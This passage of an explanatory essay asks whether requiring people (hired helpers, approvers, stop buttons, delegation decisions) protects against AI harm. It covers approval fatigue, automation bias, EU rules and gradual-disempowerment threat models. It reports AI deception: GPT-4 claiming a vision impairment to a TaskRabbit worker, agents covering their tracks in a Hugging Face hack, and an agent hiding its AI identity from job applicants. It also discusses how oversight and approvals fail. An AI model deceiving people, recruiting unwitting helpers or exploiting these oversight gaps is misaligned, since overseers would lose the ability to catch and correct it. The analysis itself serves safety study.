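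As with phishing emails, asking enough people makes it likely that at least one will agree, but some people will report a suspicious request. Suppose 5% agree, 1% report it to somebody who can stop the plan, and the rest ignore it. The probability that someone agrees before anyone reports it is then 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.01), or about 83%. A plan that needs ten helpers, each found in the same way, gets all ten before anyone reports it only about 16% of the time. A plan that needs many helpers is therefore easier to stop. Reports protect people much better than refusals do, but people report only what looks suspicious to them.

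### What the researchers did in the GPT-4 test

In the example people usually cite, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, so it asked a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

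Many retellings understate how much the researchers did. One of them suggested TaskRabbit, and a researcher operated the site because the model couldn't browse the web. They also told the model to reason out loud. It wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot, and it came up with the false excuse itself. The test showed that a 2023 model could deceive a worker in a short exchange of messages, but not that it could find and hire one by itself.

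### A marketplace where software can hire people

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs and pay people to do them. More than 776,000 people have signed up, according to the platform's own figure, reported in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 publicly visible listings two weeks after the launch. Of these, 99 had come through channels built for software, although a person may have been directing some of them. The median pay was $25.

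Workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them. The site's data listed 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including every requester that had used a software channel. Workers also saw only the task description, not what the result was for.

Very little hiring seems to have followed. Requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places offered in the 303 listings. WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days looking for work on the site and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An AI agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for a startup, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

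By the end of May, RentAHuman had more listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) counted 779 task listings, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Of the 779, 48.5% required physical action, and requesters had already cancelled just over half. The data now listed an agent or bot as the requester for 72 listings. Three quarters of those involved physical action, compared with 45% of the listings under a human label. That would make sense if agents hire people mainly for tasks the agents can't do themselves. But the 72 listings came from only 20 display names, and the labels don't prove that an AI system acted alone.

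A marketplace could block harmful requests, since it sees every request. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, 51 of them correctly. They wrote the rules after reading and classifying all 303 listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The site would also struggle to detect a harmful project that a requester had split into ordinary errands.

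### AI systems as shopkeepers and employers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office. The first attempt lost money. Newer models and better tools largely ended the weekly losses, but Anthropic still gave Claudius no way to pay, so that it would always check with a human before making purchases. People also delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and sorted out its mistakes.

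When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as its security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It dropped the offer after another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. The staff knew they were dealing with an AI system, and many enjoyed trying to trick it.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that project, has since opened two businesses that do employ people. One is Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by Luna, an agent that uses Claude. The founders signed the lease, gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. According to *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026), Luna advertised on job sites and interviewed 20 candidates by phone while the founders watched without intervening. Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees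 their pay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The lab's staff still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise.

Some applicants learned that the interviewer was an AI system only if they asked. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna explained that mentioning it in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants". This was a guess, since nobody tested how many people disclosure would put off.

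Luna has been a poor manager. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email everyone to ask who could come in. When two visitors tried to buy something in June, Luna was offline, and the human employee hadn't been authorised to take their money. The shop has made sales but no profit.

The shop's first dismissal also depended on people. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had stopped applying the attendance policy it had written. A lab employee prompted it to look up the policy. Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further prompting, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

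The lab's café in Stockholm has had similar problems. Its manager, Mona, is an AI agent that uses Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, obtained permits and hired baristas, but also ordered 6,000 napkins and often missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. Brooks (2026) reports in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental café* that by May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-time costs.

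The barista Kajetan Grzelczak knew that his boss, Mona, was an AI because it had interviewed him for half an hour. In *Can AI run a café?*, he told Zakavati that the pay was good, but that Mona messaged him at night, lost track of his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself. The lab said it would have stepped in if the pay had been too low.

These businesses show that an AI system can recruit staff through ordinary job sites, and that people will work for it. They are weaker evidence about what an AI system could do alone, because a company paid the wages, held the lease and stepped in when the agent failed. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* quotes an employee at Andon Market who called the work "the easiest job I've ever had". Such lax supervision would harm a covert project that needed careful work from its helpers.

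### What makes hiring difficult

An AI system cannot legally sign a lease or employ anyone, so Andon Labs did these things itself for both of its businesses. This limits what the system can do openly, but small errands rarely involve a written contract, and a person can lend the system their legal identity. The system also needs money to pay workers, and its owner may have given it standing permission to spend. Most payment companies check who is behind an account, although some RentAHuman listings offered payment in cryptocurrency.

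Identity checks vary even between government offices. Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a Swedish police website that didn't require BankID, the country's usual electronic identification. The application included a drawing of a street Mona had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision. Willison (2026) quotes this account in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* and objects that the police and the café's suppliers never agreed to spend time on the experiment. He wants a person to check any action by such an agent that affects outsiders. The police did notice the bad drawing, but a better model wouldn't have sent one.

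Workers may also be suspicious of the employer. One of the people Luna hired said he had been wary because of AI scams, and Grzelczak first thought the advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April. Both took the job anyway, perhaps reassured by a real company with a shop or café they could visit. A criminal employer would find that harder to offer.

### Helpers who don't know the purpose

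Crime offers better evidence on whether people notice what they are helping with. The FBI divides money mules into those who don't know they are moving stolen money, those who ignore obvious warning signs, and those who take part knowingly. In *Drops for Stuff* (2015), Shuang Hao and colleagues studied criminal groups that had people receive goods bought with stolen cards and forward them. Each helper saw parcels and labels that didn't look fraudulent, and many thought they had an ordinary parcel-forwarding job. The groups commonly stopped using them after about a month, without paying them.

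People may unknowingly help with violence as well as with paperwork and parcels. In February 2017, two women put a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they had believed they were taking part in a prank for a video. Prosecutors later dropped the murder charge against one woman and accepted a guilty plea to a lesser charge from the other, so no court finally settled what they had known. If their account is true, they carried out the last step of a killing without knowing it. The case is extreme, and the suspected organisers were people who could deal with the women in person.

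Even so, helpers can be scarce. In a 2012 paper, the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued that thieves had far more stolen bank passwords than mules to move the money, so the number of mules limited the thefts, even though any one mule could be replaced. AI could increase the supply of helpers, since software can contact many more people at once than a criminal can. It could also lead more people to report such requests, if they learn to recognize them.

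A helper who doesn't know what a task is for is not a chokepoint. But the requester can hide the purpose of some tasks much more easily than others, because helpers usually have to know more when the work is harder and longer. A courier sees only a box, while a laboratory technician who spends months on a project sees the materials and results, and has the training to question what they are for.

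### Robots instead of helpers

An AI system that used a robot would not need to persuade or deceive anyone. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight employees without robotics expertise split into two teams and tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. At that time, Claude Opus 4.1 got stuck when it tried the tasks alone because it couldn't work out how to connect to the robot.

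In the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, gave the first instruction, and approved the model's commands and its moves from one task to the next. The model had to connect to the robot's camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), write a program to control the robot, track its position and detect the ball.

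| Who did the work | Four tasks that both teams finished | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | not finished |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

Opus 4.7 then failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but couldn't correct the robot's movements well enough to bring the ball back. People using a hand controller had done this after some practice, but neither team had written a program that could. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely do the same with more time and supporting software.

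The five completed tasks were mostly programming, which AI models were already good at. The comparison was with beginners, and the robot came with working software for walking and balance. So Project Fetch is strong evidence that a model can quickly take control of a ready-made machine, but much weaker evidence about whether that machine can then do a person's work.

Tests by people who don't sell robots suggest this was still a long way off in late 2025. In that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, run by Stanford researchers, software had to control a simulated robot through 50 household tasks, and the winning entry scored about 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Real homes are harder in many ways, because objects slip, bend and break. The veteran roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that videos of people at work can't teach a robot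 to use its hands well, because they leave out touch. Brooks has a commercial interest, since he runs a company that makes a different kind of robot. Both assessments are more than a year old, and model progress since then may have made them too pessimistic.

Robots already work well where people have arranged the surroundings for them, as in warehouses and automated laboratories. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June that AI could already run a vending machine business without people, and guessed that it could do the same for something like Walmart in two years and for health care in five. He named regulation and physical unpredictability as the obstacles, not a lack of intelligence. These are rough guesses, and his company depends on interest in such businesses.

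### Does AI need hands?

Some people expect AI's dependence on human physical labor to protect us for years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can limit an AI system's power to change its surroundings even as its capability grows. AI-run businesses give this view some support. The AI systems Luna and Mona struggled to run a small shop and a café, even with money, a legal employer and cooperative staff. An AI system working against people's interests would have to manage a far harder project while hiding its purpose, and any helper might expose it. It would also need people to keep the electricity on and repair its computers until robots could do that work.

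*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that an AI agent able to hire people through ordinary task sites gains all the physical abilities a person has, such as driving, moving objects and meeting other people. Karnofsky argued more broadly in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, that a large population of capable AI systems could gain human allies by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening people. On this view, Luna's mistakes are a temporary weakness of a 2026 model, and strangers will still be willing to work for later models.

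Much of the disagreement disappears once the task is specified. The need for a person is already a weak barrier to a single errand that looks harmless, because an AI system needs only one helper who asks few questions. It is a much stronger barrier to projects that need many skilled people for months, or that would collapse if one of them talked. Soldiers and officials helping to seize a state, for instance, can usually see what they are taking part in. Most catastrophic pathways probably need both kinds of work.

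Better evidence would come from giving an AI agent a budget and a harmless physical project with many stages, then leaving it to find helpers without a company stepping in when it got stuck. Researchers could count how often it finished, how many helpers worked out what the project was, and how many told anyone. If agents kept failing even as they got better at office work, or if helpers often reported them, that would support the view that the need for people offers protection. If agents finished such projects cheaply and helpers rarely asked questions, that need would offer little protection. For robots, the best evidence would be months of varied work in buildings that were new to them, including repairs to the robots, with no person nearby or operating them remotely.

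## When does a required human approval prevent harm?

Approval is the easiest human step to add to a process. A company can change its software in an afternoon so that an AI system has to wait for an employee to press a button. It is much harder to make sure that the employee would refuse when approving would lead to harm.

An approval can prevent harm only if it meets five conditions. The approver must see what they are really approving, understand it, have time to consider it, and be able to refuse without suffering for it. The action must also be impossible without their consent. An approval that meets all five is a chokepoint, as long as the approver doesn't want the harm.

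Suppose a school sends home a consent form for a day trip that includes swimming in a lake, and one child can barely swim. That child's parent would refuse if the form worked as intended, but it can fail in five ways.

| Condition | How the consent form can fail |
|---|---|
| The parent sees what the school is really asking for | The form lists "outdoor activities" and leaves out the lake |
| The parent understands it | The form lists an "open-water session", which the parent takes to be a boat trip |
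| The parent has time | The child produces the form at the door while the bus waits |
| The parent can refuse without penalty | Children who stay behind spend the day alone in the school office |
| The child can't go without consent | The parent refuses, and the school takes the child anyway |

In the first four cases the parent signs, and the school's records look the same as if the parent had considered the trip carefully.

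Approvals at work fail in the same ways. The people who approved the transfer of Bybit's ether never saw the real transaction. Lack of time is probably a more common cause of failure. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, describes a similar problem among the people who check decisions to ban Gmail accounts. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says they have many cases and a tight schedule, and may not be good at judging such decisions anyway.

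Refusing may cause only an inconvenience. A programmer who rejects an AI agent's command immediately loses time finding another way to do the job, whereas the harm from approving will probably never happen.

### Trusting the machine too much

Even an approver with enough time to check a machine's output may not do so, because automation bias makes people too ready to trust the machine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to place breast X-rays in standard categories, showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

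| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Every radiologist could see the X-ray and could have disagreed with the suggestion. Part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping them, since the comparison isn't with radiologists who worked alone. Radiologists with more expertise were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but even the very experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong.

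Approvers also get worse at spotting a problem when problems are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a particular kind of object. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Judging a computer command is a different task from searching an image, but problems are also rare for someone who supervises a good AI system, and as the system improves, that person gets less practice at finding them.

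### What a 97% approval rate means

Some of the best data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask users before running commands on their computers. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That rate isn't proof of carelessness, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous requests that the user catches, and f the share of harmless requests that the user turns down anyway, perhaps after a change of mind. Then:

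Approval rate = 1 − [d × c + (1 − d) × f]

Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous and users turn down 3% of the harmless ones. They would then approve 96.9% of all requests if they caught every dangerous one, and 97.0% if they caught none. Researchers can therefore learn almost nothing from the approval rate about c, the share of dangerous requests that users catch, which is the number that matters for safety. To measure c, they have to plant requests they know are dangerous.

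Anthropic studied 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, an obviously dangerous command, which did nothing if approved, appeared in place of an ordinary one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests, a decline often called *approval fatigue*.

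The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work and may have paid less attention. But that doesn't easily explain why they did worse as the session went on, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Another limitation is that Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

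Adding the testers to the checker would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The checker missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. If the two had made mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people using the two modes may have been doing different kinds of work.

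Users do push back on larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan leaves more room for disagreement than a single command does, which explains part of the higher rejection rate, but the rate also suggests that people engage more when an agent asks them about something they have a view on.

Before Anthropic changed the default in August, 62% of users had at some point switched off approval requests or given a standing authorisation by telling the program not to ask again about a type of command. For these users, the realistic alternative to an automated checker was often no check. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

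### Approving first or stopping later

As users gain experience, they tend to approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt the agent more often. Blockchain News reports the main figures from an earlier study of Claude Code, which Anthropic published in February. New users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rose above 40% by the time they had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. The longest sessions also grew, with some users leaving the agent to work for more than forty minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

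*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that some of this may come from users changing a default setting that never suited them, rather than from growing trust. Part of the rise in interruptions may have an equally mundane cause, since someone who approves every step can object at that point and has less need to interrupt.

Stopping an action is a weaker safeguard than approving it, because it depends on somebody noticing. If an approver falls asleep, the action waits. If the person with the stop button falls asleep, the action continues. A stop prevents the harm only if:

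time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time until the harm is irreversible

Some harms unfold slowly enough for a person to stop them partway, but others happen too fast. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over AISI's test network, so a person who checked its work every hour would have had many chances to stop it. An instant bank transfer finishes within seconds, so only an approval or a delay can prevent it. Stopping an agent can also cause damage. If someone halts an agent halfway through moving a company's records, some of the records may end up in neither place.

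Watching an agent and stopping it when necessary takes less attention than approving each step. One person can watch an agent carry out hundreds of steps and intervene once, whereas approving the same steps takes hundreds of decisions, most of them pointless. Watching is often the better use of people's time when they can undo the work.

### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys about 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms that help governments make decisions. Green first argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them. In studies, people working with algorithms often follow bad advice, and they also override good advice.

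Green builds on this to argue that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed or controversial algorithm easier to adopt, because it reassures critics that a person will catch the mistakes. When the person misses one, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that person. Requiring human oversight could therefore leave the public worse off than having no rule, if the agency would otherwise have rejected the algorithm. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an opinion article in which Green and a co-author wrote that even "meaningful" human involvement is no antidote to these harms.

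A person who supervises a machine can be blamed for failing at a job that people are known to do badly. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The operator, whom Uber had assigned to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. US safety investigators named this as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to a car that mostly drove itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

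Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a "human in the loop" is fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, from the White House's national framework to new state laws.

The main reply to Green is that engineers can design and test oversight like any other safety device. Airports already do this with baggage screeners. Software inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, notifies the screeners afterwards, and records each screener's catch rate. The fakes also mean that screeners see weapons more often, which should help them notice real ones.

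Green accepts much of this. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that its oversight works and submit the case to public review. The disagreement is mostly about whether agencies would test their reviewers honestly and drop a system when the reviewers failed. An agency that has already paid for a system has a reason to avoid an honest test.

His evidence also applies only partly to AI agents. An official who reviews a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend may not learn for years, if ever, whether it was right, while a programmer can discover within minutes that a command deleted the wrong files. Oversight of agents should therefore be easier to test, at least for harms that show up quickly.

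### Making better use of people's attention

The easiest improvement is to ask for approval only when an action is rare and can't be undone. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and its supervisor has 50 minutes to review the requests, each gets 15 seconds. If only ten of those actions are irreversible and the rest go ahead automatically, the supervisor can spend five minutes on each of the ten. The work also moves faster. Anthropic reports that business customers who let the automated checker handle approvals complete about 25% more code changes, though the customers who adopted it first may already have been more productive. However, somebody has to sort the actions in advance, and a dangerous action put on the wrong list will go ahead without anyone reviewing it.

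Requiring two people to approve an action guards against one person's mistake or corruption. Armed forces use a two-person rule for handling nuclear weapons. Such a rule takes twice the staff time, and the action has to wait for the slower person. It also works poorly if the second person relies on the first. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine in a children's hospital, where the rules required a second nurse to check many of the doses independently. In nearly all of these checks, the first nurse had already told the second what to expect. The researchers found no significant link between the required double checks and fewer errors. For a check to be independent, the second nurse has to work out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer, which takes longer.

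A delay gives people time to have second thoughts or to hear from somebody else. It takes up no one's attention unless a person acts during the wait, but it achieves nothing if nobody does. The main drawback is that it slows people down, and almost all of them are honest users. If one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent, a one-day hold on every transfer delays 9,999 honest ones to give someone a chance to stop the fraudulent one. British banks reduce this problem by holding only suspicious payments. Delays are also a bad idea when waiting is dangerous, as with urgent security fixes.

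The fourth design is to confirm a request through a separate channel. An accounts clerk who receives an email with a supplier's new bank details can phone the supplier on a number already on file. The call takes a few minutes of two people's time, and a request that arrives at night may have to wait until morning. But unlike the employee at Arup, the clerk doesn't depend on the sender for evidence that the request is real.

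In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), applies the same principle to AI systems, arguing that no single model should control both what a system does and the evidence people use to judge it. An approver who reads an agent's summary of its next action is relying on the agent to describe that action accurately. A description from separate software costs more to build but gives the approver a better chance of seeing the real action.

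### What the rules require

The most detailed legal requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers systems the law classes as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias), disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

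Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively". This mostly means that they must be able to intervene, not that they must approve each action. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for uses such as policing and border control. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with suitable training and authority. How much these rules achieve will depend on how regulators interpret "effectively". The standard could be demanding if they ask for measurements of how often overseers catch errors, or weak if they accept the mere presence of a stop button.

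Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law was published in the EU's official journal on 24 July and came into force three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The postponement covers the Act's main block of high-risk requirements, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 14 is part of that block.

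On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it builds itself. Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure even if the model completes the task (Reuters, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). Any AI systems the model delegates work to must also obey shutdown instructions, and neither users nor the businesses that deploy the model can override the code's central prohibitions (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027.

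The code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, but training doesn't always produce the behaviour a developer wants. In his October essay, Nadella therefore puts the controls outside the model. He compares a model to a powerful employee who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's influence, and wants companies to limit what it can reach, record what it does and assume from the start that it is compromised. He also wants an authorised person to always be able to pause it or shut it down mid-task. He traces the idea of outside controls to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Outside controls still work when training has failed, and a model trained not to resist is easier to control.

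Nadella doesn't explain how the authorised person would know in time that a model needs stopping. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Reuters that one reason for urgency was July's hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by a swarm of roughly 700 OpenAI agents, which at times tried to cover their tracks. No person could follow 700 agents in real time, so the authorised person would need other software to alert them. If that software is an AI model, it may create what Nadella calls "nested black boxes", with one system nobody fully understands monitoring another. He wants every meaningful action to leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, but this would help an investigator afterwards more than a supervisor with minutes to decide.

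## Can catastrophe follow when people approve every step?

Approvals, delays and stop buttons all deal with one action at a time, but some harms build up from many actions that each deserved approval. In most rich countries, for example, doctors control access to antibiotics. They understand what they are signing and can refuse. Drug-resistant bacteria still caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019, partly because of all the antibiotics doctors had prescribed. Those prescriptions were often sensible for the individual patient, and refusing any one of them would not have made a noticeable difference.

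Some researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe if people handed one task after another to AI systems, each for a good reason, until nobody could correct the results. This could happen without a coup or a careless approver. It does require people to give AI systems authority, so the human steps are mandatory taken together. But no single step is a chokepoint, because someone who refuses to delegate may lose business to someone who doesn't.

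### Why institutions might stop serving people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues set out the best-known version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people vote and choose what to buy, and part is that these institutions can't function without people.

1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's labour, consent and spending.
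2. AI reduces that need.
3. Competition rewards those who delegate to AI and penalises those who hold back.
4. People therefore lose influence over institutions, and a loss in one area causes losses in others. Whoever gains economic power, for instance, can use it to shape politics and culture.

All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in itself.

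Oil states provide a rough test of the first premise, because a government that gets its money from oil needs less from its people. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and still is. So good institutions can last, at least for some decades, after a government stops depending on its people in the ways that helped to create them. But even oil states need soldiers and clerks, and nobody has seen how a government behaves when it needs hardly anyone.

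So far, the second premise is true only in places. AI agents started more than 40% of proposed code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). But software is an extreme case, and the AI managers in San Francisco and Stockholm still had to hire people to serve customers. Governments also still need people's consent, as long as their soldiers and officials are human. Spending is the weakest part of the premise, because money from dividends or a state benefit buys as much as a wage does. Companies would keep serving anyone with an income, so this worry depends on who owns the machines and whether everyone else gets a share.

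A toy example illustrates the third premise. Two rival companies each earn 50 if neither lets AI run its operations. If only one does, it earns 70 and its rival earns 20. If both do, they compete away the savings and earn 45 each. Each company earns more by delegating, whatever the other does (70 rather than 50, or 45 rather than 20), so both delegate and earn less than if neither had. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI companies, which may hand most of their software research to AI agents under pressure from competitors. It warns that people would then oversee the work less effectively, and that some of the resulting damage might be hard to notice and hard to undo.

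Competition doesn't always have this effect. Companies lose out when they delegate to a system that does the job badly, and the law can change their incentives. Airlines would save money by flying with one pilot, but regulators require two on large passenger aircraft, so no airline loses business by employing both.

### Can people take authority back?

The people who own the companies could still dismiss a manager, whether human or AI, but this protects only owners, and the richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households own. Owners also delegate their control. People who save for a pension through a fund rarely know which companies it holds or how it votes at shareholder meetings. An AI system could eventually run the companies, manage the fund and cast its votes, all with the savers' consent.

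People would also keep their votes, which don't depend on having a job. Politicians court pensioners, who do little paid work, and this is a good reason to doubt that people would lose their influence as soon as they lost their jobs. But an election result counts only if officials carry it out, and a few companies that paid most of a country's taxes could greatly influence what the parties offered.

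The most practical objection to the gradual disempowerment argument is that people can change their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. A year later its chief executive said that focusing on lower costs had reduced quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Klarna could do this because customers complained quickly and plenty of people still knew how to do the job. Neither condition would hold for a task whose failures take ten years to appear and that nobody has done by hand for twenty. The argument is strongest for work of that kind and fairly weak for customer service.

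### Vulnerable before anything has gone wrong

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that society could be in danger well before any AI system misbehaves. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it, such as an AI system with the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction. They expect economic and strategic pressure to bring society to this state unless someone deliberately manages that pressure.

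Permissions approved one at a time can together give an AI agent more power than anyone intended. Suppose a company lets an agent read invoices in March, pay them in June and add new suppliers in September. Each permission is the least the agent needs for its new task, and a manager considers each one carefully before approving it. By September the agent can add a supplier and pay it. Accountants have long given these two powers to different employees, but a manager who looks only at the September request may not notice that the agent has both. Stix and colleagues recommend giving AI systems only the permissions each task requires. The permissions in this example meet that standard, so somebody probably also has to review the whole set from time to time.

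Stix and colleagues think it very likely that a society in this state would eventually face a threat of losing control, because AI would still malfunction occasionally even if developers had solved how to give it the right goals. Whether this is so depends on how the risk changes over time. If a trigger has a 1% chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 26%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. Stix and colleagues give no figures of their own, and they leave gradual disempowerment out of their analysis because it is so uncertain. But both arguments describe people granting authority in a series of defensible steps whose combined effect no one approved.

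The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) claims in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact so that the total is much greater than the sum of the parts, and that the total could be an existential catastrophe. For example, mass unemployment, surveillance and disinformation might interact. People without jobs can't strike, surveillance makes protest riskier, and disinformation makes it harder for them to agree on whom to blame. Each problem removes a way of dealing with the others, so a small group could accumulate power without seizing it.

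Bales assumes that power starts out spread among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals. His model therefore doesn't rely on the assumptions that sceptics of AI takeover most often reject. However, he deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, such as better defence against cyberattacks, which can also reinforce one another. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study.

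### What an 88% human share measures

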